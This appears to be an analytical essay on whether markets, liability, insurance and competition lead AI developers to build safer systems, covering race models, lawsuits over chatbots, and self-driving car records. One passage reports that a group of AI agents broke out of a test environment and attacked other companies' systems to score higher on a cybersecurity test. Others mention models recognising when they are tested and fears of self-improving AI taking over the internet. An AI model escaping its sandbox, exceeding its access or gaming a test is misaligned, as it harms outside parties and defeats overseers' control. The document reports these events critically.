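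Dai concludes from this that safety research could do more harm than good when an obvious problem is holding back a dangerous system, because solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner welcomed the effect of such solutions on releases, but it worries Dai, because a solution convincing enough to permit a release may cover only the problems people can see. He thinks making a hidden problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

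One reply, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve the obvious problems of today's models to learn how to solve the hidden ones. Another is that some problems are more obvious than others, and working on a half-understood problem often helps other people understand it.

A more basic objection is that leaders may not stop even for a problem they can see. A commenter on Dai's essay cited Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. A major buyer went ahead right after a very public failure, though this isn't a clean test, because the chatbot was offensive rather than impossible to stop. Another commenter thought that people with the right incentives can be remarkably good at not noticing problems they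 could easily understand.

### Would people deploy a system that might kill them?

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that even people who fully understand the danger and care about humanity may have good personal reasons to create such systems.

In one of her examples, someone can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. They believe that systems like the AI lawyer are gradually taking power away from humanity, and they care a lot about this. But their own case contributes almost nothing to it, so they save the money. In another example, someone must decide whether to release the largest model yet, which they think has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens everyone. Cancelling the project would badly damage their career, and although they value humanity's future a lot, they don't value it enough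 for a 1% risk to outweigh that damage.

Grace adds that the harm may take decades to arrive, and that people usually care much less about future strangers than about themselves. Each person may also expect others to use the dangerous system anyway, in which case refusing achieves very little.

Executives have some reason to prevent a disaster that would kill them too, but Weil argued in his interview with Filan that their own deaths are a tiny part of the total loss. A rough calculation supports this. Filan mentioned that American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 disaster in the earlier example would kill everyone. At $10 million per life, halving the risk would be worth $5,000 a year to each person. The precaution costs $1 billion. It would be worth $40 trillion to all eight billion people together, but an executive who valued their own life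 at a hundred times the agencies' figure would pay only $500,000 for it.

Self-preservation works best against dangers that a company's leaders believe are large and close, and that they can avoid by stopping. Hardly anyone would release a system that they thought had a 50% chance of killing them within a year, whatever the bonus. A commenter on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* points out that an employee who resigns can expect to be replaced, whereas a chief executive decides where the company's money goes. A chief executive who feared for their life could therefore do something about it. However, they wouldn't expect stopping to save them if they thought a rival would build the same system, and people who think the danger is that large may be less likely to run such a company.

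### Making developers pay

Weil wants the law to give AI companies more reason to prevent harm. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that victims of an AI system would generally have to prove negligence under current American law. They would have to name a reasonable precaution, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury. That is very hard when even the developer doesn't know how to make the system safe.

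Weil therefore proposes strict liability. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that remain very risky even when everyone is careful. They could add training and releasing unpredictable AI systems to that category, or state legislatures could do so by statute. Shavell found that negligence rules work better than strict liability on judgment-proof companies, but he assumed that courts know the right level of care, and Weil thinks they can't know this for AI. Under strict liability, the developer, who has most of the expertise, decides how much care to take.

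Meanwhile, families have been testing existing law by suing over chatbots and self-harm. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge also rejected the company's free-speech defence "for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025).

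Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle the case before a verdict, Nolan reported in January in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), they also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents didn't disclose and that judges still had to approve. A settlement costs the companies money, but it doesn't establish what the law requires of other developers.

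OpenAI faces more suits, and a California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and said it expected them to join the others.

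OpenAI disputes that its product caused such deaths. In the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Even with a full record of the conversations, the two sides can disagree about what caused the harm.

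Other suits concern harm to outsiders. After a murder-suicide, the estates of both the killer and the victim sued OpenAI. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the cases, Courthouse News reported. The claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, though strict product liability still requires proof that the product was defective. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

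None of these rulings decides whether a developer must pay for what its chatbot said. But they show that claims can survive the first attempts to dismiss them, which gives developers some reason to be careful. However, a lawsuit needs a surviving plaintiff, a working court and a company with money. Human extinction would leave none of them, and a disaster that killed a million people would probably bankrupt the company before most families received anything.

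### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for such disasters before they happen. When a system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, to reflect the larger risk.

In an example he gave Filan, the probability that a system causes a million deaths is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is 1 in 1,000,000. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives 100 expected deaths from the smaller catastrophe and 8,000 from extinction, counting only people alive today. At $10 million per death, the 8,100 expected deaths come to $81 billion. If the company could expect 100 successful suits over near misses, it would owe about $810 million in punitive damages in each.

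In the worked example, this would replace a $10 trillion bill that the company couldn't pay with an expected bill of $10 billion a year, which it could pay. Halving the risk would then save the company $5 billion a year, as much as it saves society. Weil thinks juries wouldn't have to estimate the risk accurately in every case, as long as their estimates weren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay.

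American law does not currently support this. Weil says that courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. In February he was still proposing the idea, together with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to an advertisement for his talk (Harvard, 2026).

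Weil accepts that the scheme would also work badly if developers expected few near misses, as they might if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He also accepts that it could encourage companies to eliminate small, embarrassing failures without making large ones less likely. To limit this, he would award the heaviest damages where precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. If only one near miss ever reached court, the $81 billion in damages would take most of what a $100 billion company owns, so a somewhat larger risk would bring damages the company couldn't pay, making it judgment-proof again.

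### Insurers and certifiers

A company with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 judgment spends seven tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. The company then pays for the expected harm through its premium, before anything goes wrong.

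Whether compulsory insurance makes a company more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. If the insurer can, and charges less for them, Shavell found that the company takes the right amount of care. If it can't, a fully insured company in his model takes no care, because an accident costs it nothing and care doesn't lower its premium. He imagined an electricity company with $200 million of its own that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The company might then skip inspections or staff training that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk. AI insurers could also find precautions hard to judge, because even the developers don't fully understand their systems.

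Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous abilities, so a developer couldn't train or release such a system until an insurer agreed to take the risk. This would help when the developer's leaders are too optimistic. But he told Filan in 2024 that policies tended to be capped at around $10 billion, a thousandth of the harm in the worked example.

In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. A few specialists, such as Armilla, sell policies for AI failures. But an insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay the claim.

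Certification addresses the information problem more directly. An outside body tests the model and publishes the result, so buyers in the earlier example could recognise the careful developer and pay it $120. Certification also happens before release, so it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. But a certifier can report only what its tests reveal, and Bengio and colleagues found that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. A certifier that approves a dangerous product usually ruins its reputation, but that would be no penalty after a disaster that no customers survived.

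Shavell considered direct safety regulation as another remedy. A rule that a company must obey before it starts work applies even if the company could never pay for an accident. But the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the regulator knows what to require, and a company that follows it still has too much reason to engage in a dangerous activity, because it doesn't pay for the harm it still causes.

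## Does competition between developers weaken safety?

Tsoy's model contains only one developer, so it leaves out the rivalry that worries many critics most. A developer with a very safe AI system may still lose its customers to a rival that releases a more capable one six months earlier. Most researchers who have modelled such races conclude that competition makes AI more dangerous, but some have found conditions in which rivals would restrain each other.

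### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (completely safe). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

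If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on Δ (delta), its lead over the runner-up, and e, how much the teams hate losing to each other. When e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will therefore overtake unless the leader keeps its own safety level down to:

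s = Δ/e

If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams dislike each other half as much (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they make it closer. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With e = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

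Knowing teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. In three quarters of races, the leader's true advantage is below 0.5, so a leader who learns how close the rival is will cut safety further.

All of this assumes that the race ends and that whoever finishes first gets a large reward. Askell and colleagues point out that AI developers may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would still reward speed, especially when the companies are close together. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell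 them.

### Five things that help rivals cooperate

The same three researchers treat careful development as a game in which each company can cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defect. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- **High Trust:** each company is confident that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared Upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate.
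- **Low Exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the other doesn't.
- **Low Advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting a rival's caution.
- **Shared Downside:** both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

For example, suppose two companies earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its rival earns 12. Each company therefore earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, even if it trusts the rival to be careful, so both end up with 4 instead of 10.

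Now suppose a liability law cuts the careless company's 12 to 8. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, care pays better when 10p is more than 8p + 4(1 − p), which means when p is above two thirds. Changing one more number reduces the trust that a company needs:

| Change, once the law is in place | Factor | Trust needed for care to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low Advantage | 67% |
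| Two careful companies earn 12 each, not 10 | Shared Upside | 50% |
| A company that is careful alone earns 2, not 0 | Low Exposure | 50% |
| Two careless companies earn 1 each, not 4 | Shared Downside | 33% |

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have a further reason to cooperate, because a rival can punish carelessness later. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-off examples like this one make the problem look harder than it is. But trust can also collapse, because a company that shows less trust in its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it less.

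### Can a shared danger slow both sides?

An AI disaster would be an extreme case of Shared Downside. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when the risk of such a disaster would lead two profit-maximising developers to slow down without government intervention.

In their model, each developer can change its speed at any time, from a stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is below that maximum. Once the leading developer gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both developers' profits. Until a disaster happens, a developer's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at a rate β (beta) for each unit its rival adds.

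The developers can race at full speed or pace themselves to match safety research. If both pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress keeps eating into its profits. These two amounts divide the possible levels of danger into three ranges. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1:

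- **Danger below 0.5:** The companies race. Both prefer this to pacing together, so they have no collective action problem to solve. The public might still want them to stop, but the companies count only their own lost profits.
- **Danger between 0.5 and 1:** Either outcome can last. Both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless.
- **Danger above 1:** Constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

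In one example, the danger level is 0.9 and a company with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up, then racing again. If the rival races throughout, slowing down first is worth 0.3396 for each unit of the company's current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising company keep racing.

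Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth. But pacing also requires them to start close enough to the safe level. If safety research is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a rival sees a new model only some time after its developer has built it. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a developer that cheats can build before the rival responds. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough.

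In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are less hopeful that fear will restrain developers. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a disaster. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though the winner should expect to lose more than it gains from building the AI. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

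In the same model, however, a cautious company has some influence. If it can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. This only works if the company can't quietly drop its commitment.

### How much faster do racing developers go?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to quantify the race between AI developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

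Developers can use their computing power, or compute, to serve customers, to make models more capable or to make them safer. At full speed, they put 45% into serving customers, 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research. The danger at any moment is:

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from a model of the current capability being in use, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

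Slowing down gives developers time to learn more before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the risk.

Two forces still push developers to hurry. The first is that whoever arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The second is an externality. A catastrophe at one company would destroy the future value of all of them, but each company counts only its own loss.

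Let V be the amount by which total danger falls if all three developers delay by a month. If a common rule made them all wait, no developer's chance of winning the prize would change. Each would lose only 0.25% from receiving its money a month later, so the delay would be worthwhile if V were above 0.25%.

A developer that waits alone also loses 0.25% from the delay, plus about 2.5% from its lower chance of winning the prize. In return it gets a third of the reduction in danger, V/3. It will wait only if V is above 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

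The table gives the results for several situations. Safety research takes 5% of compute in all of them.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | **18 months** | **75%** |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
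| Common rule | 0.06% | **69 months** | **6%** |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A shared rule that cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute nearly halts that research, and its effect depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. If the delay is one year rather than more than four, the chance of catastrophe is still almost half.

Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the harm from their own research, removing the prize closes only 39%. The order matters because the prize and developers' failure to count all the harm strengthen each other.

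### Restraint, audits and openness

If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound everyone. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three to go slowly would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

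Making every developer spend more on safety helps less than one might expect. If all three put 25% of their compute into safety research, they also raise capability research to 75%, using compute that would have served customers. The risk falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if they also followed a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that covers audits but not speed, could reduce the risk without slowing the race.

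Full openness works much better in the model. If developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so the prize would no longer give them a reason to rush. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry, so its share of the benefits would match its share of the danger. Developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

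### Where the numbers come from

None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the prize to produce that split. The model then calculates how far the results under a common rule would differ from that starting point.

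There are also conditions in which no strength of prize can produce the assumed race:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- The safety regime used to set the value of safety research leaves a risk above about 49%. (The main scenario uses 40%.)
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having models in use, as opposed to making them more capable.

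Developers could still race despite these failures. If the prize keeps its original strength and the takeoff period lasts 12 months, they put 95% of their compute into capability research. When the danger is below 11.8%, impatience and the externality are enough to raise that share above 50% even without a prize.

The results depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, although those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8%. Removing the prize would then close 69% of the gap if done before removing the externality and 20% if done after, so the externality would be the larger cause on average.

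A more serious limitation for this question is that the model fixes safety spending and doesn't count customers' payments during the takeoff towards the developers' goal. It therefore leaves out the incentives that optimists rely on most, such as a bank's refusal to buy an unreliable system. It shows how strong the pressure to hurry could be without such incentives.

### An experiment with human players

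In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, recruited online, as rival companies in a race. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

The payoffs also favoured unsafe development. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player was safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it.

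The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 90%, had a 60% chance of losing everything.

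The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who were more willing to gamble in a separate test didn't choose it more often.

Looking for other patterns, the researchers found that when the players were level, a participant who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice next if the rival had just made one. Participants were also more likely to switch to playing safe after seeing the rival do so.

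The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter with each step of lead, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these patterns don't establish cause and effect.

Unlike in an AI race, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Two unsafe players also earned more per round than two safe ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that harmed everyone. It does suggest that people copy their rivals, which could spread caution as well as carelessness.

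### Why the models disagree

Competition can raise safety in Tsoy's model because safer deployers win customers. In the racing models, the fastest developer wins. Real developers face both kinds of competition at once, since they sell current AI systems to customers that care about mistakes, such as hospitals, while hurrying to build the next system. A developer could therefore have an excellent safety record with the systems it sells and still take large risks in building the next one.

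The models also differ in whether companies can respond to each other. Gan's developers each choose one level of research for the whole takeoff period, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can do both at any time, which lets them pace themselves without a government. Gan's pessimistic result for voluntary promises is partly due to the assumption that developers can't react to each other, and Gan accepts that letting them do so could change the speed of the race. Real companies can react to their rivals' actions, but only those they can observe.

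This also explains why knowledge of rivals is dangerous in one model and helpful in another. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns about a close rival can only cut its precautions. When companies interact repeatedly, the same knowledge lets them detect cheating. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful if companies can still change course, and may do harm near the end of a race that they all expect to be decisive.

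Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way rivalry could raise safety, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

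This is plausible, since developers compete fiercely for skilled researchers. But it works only for practices that outsiders can see, and companies will copy easy ones more readily than one that delays them by six months. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. The evidence is also his own account of his company's success.

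### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

The heads of the leading developers publicly discussed this problem for much of 2026. In June, Anthropic suggested a global arrangement to slow or pause AI development. It said all the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. OpenAI replied that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

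That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The targets included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

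On September 12, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
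2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. The slowdown depended on other companies and on governments.

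His rivals responded quickly. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. xAI's Elon Musk also agreed that development should slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported pacing too, and had earlier proposed a standards body, according to SmarterX.

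The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. But OpenAI postponed its share sale, citing safety.

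These events fit the racing models fairly well. The companies' leaders said they wanted to go slower, but almost all made this conditional on others doing the same. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that even a company that isn't especially public-spirited might support industry-wide rules, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The events also count against the strong version of the optimists' claim, because Amodei himself wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

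A more cynical explanation fits just as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that unrestrained competition is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had told Scientific American in June that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier call was genuine. Public statements can't settle this, since a sincere leader and a self-interested one would both ask for rules that bind their rivals. A company making a large sacrifice that its rivals didn't share would be better evidence. OpenAI's pause in training is perhaps the nearest example, but it followed a breach that the company could hardly ignore.

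Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to release products more slowly as collusion. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter developers from working together on safety even when it would clearly help. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a joint pause. Companies therefore have a good reason to involve the government, though they can also use the law as an excuse for waiting to act.

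By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, checks by evaluators could make a slowdown easier to sustain by shortening the time a company can hide its progress, but only if its rivals learn what the evaluators find.

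## Has the market rewarded safer AI products so far?

Economic models show which way incentives could push AI companies, and by the end of 2026 those companies had been selling products long enough to have a track record. If the optimists' first claim is right, safer products should have sold better because they were safer, and companies should have fixed faults because the faults were costing them money. Careless companies should have lost money as a result of their carelessness.

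A company that is good at safety is often good at other things too, so it is hard to tell whether safety explains its sales. When a product hurts someone in public, customers, investors and regulators all react at about the same time, so it is also hard to tell whose reaction mattered.

### Four makers of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful case because their faults can kill people and several companies have tried to sell similar products. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four of these companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded cautiously and published safety data voluntarily. Cruise, a unit of General Motors, was more aggressive and had a worse safety record. Critics have often accused Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax attitude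 to safety. By 2025, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was shutting down and Uber had sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, though they left open how much Tesla's approach would hurt it.

Waymo's safety record is very good. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common than for human drivers. These are the company's own figures, but it must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and it lists the reports it counted so that others can check the figures.

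Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large relative to people driving the newest cars. However, analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars in Waymo's data drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

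Cruise also announced that in its first million driverless miles it had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the study behind the human figure may have counted some crashes twice, which would make human drivers look worse than they were. In their own comparison, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than Uber's human drivers in the city, and Cruise's crashed more often. They warn that the samples were too small to be conclusive. Passengers choosing between the two companies in the summer of 2023 would have seen both claim to be safer than human drivers.

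In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Its stated reasons were the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). KQED noted that the unit was losing money and that the decision followed the suspension.

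The regulator acted so quickly that nobody can know whether passengers would have abandoned Cruise without its intervention. The market probably mattered more after the suspension, because a suspended company still has to pay its engineers while a rival carries passengers. This made the suspension much more expensive than it would have been for a monopolist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that losing the licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, which is hard to reconcile with their description of regulation's role as "small but helpful".

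Uber's story is similar. One of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The state's governor suspended its tests there, and in 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora. Since 2025 Uber has offered rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. It left developing self-driving cars to a company that was better at it, which is roughly what an optimist about market incentives would hope for.

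### Tesla keeps going, and Waymo needs a push

Tesla fits the pattern less well. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car that has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026). In October, NHTSA also began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Tesla still plans to expand the service.

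Most Teslas on the road still have a human driver, who can let the software do much of the driving. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving this software in July 2026, the most in any month so far. Four were fatal. The public had not connected any of these four with the software, so customers could not consider its role in them when deciding what to buy.

These counts don't show that Tesla's software drives worse than people do, because Tesla has many cars and the counts don't include how far they drove. Chen and Shladover describe the same gap in the rules for driverless cars, where the federal regulator requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway. Publishing mileage lets a careful company stand out, but buyers still can't tell how much worse a less open company is.

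Even Waymo has had faults that its customers gave it little reason to fix. In December 2025 it recalled its cars because they could drive past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The regulator has opened an inquiry into 2,895 of them to find out whether the recall's software update worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car.

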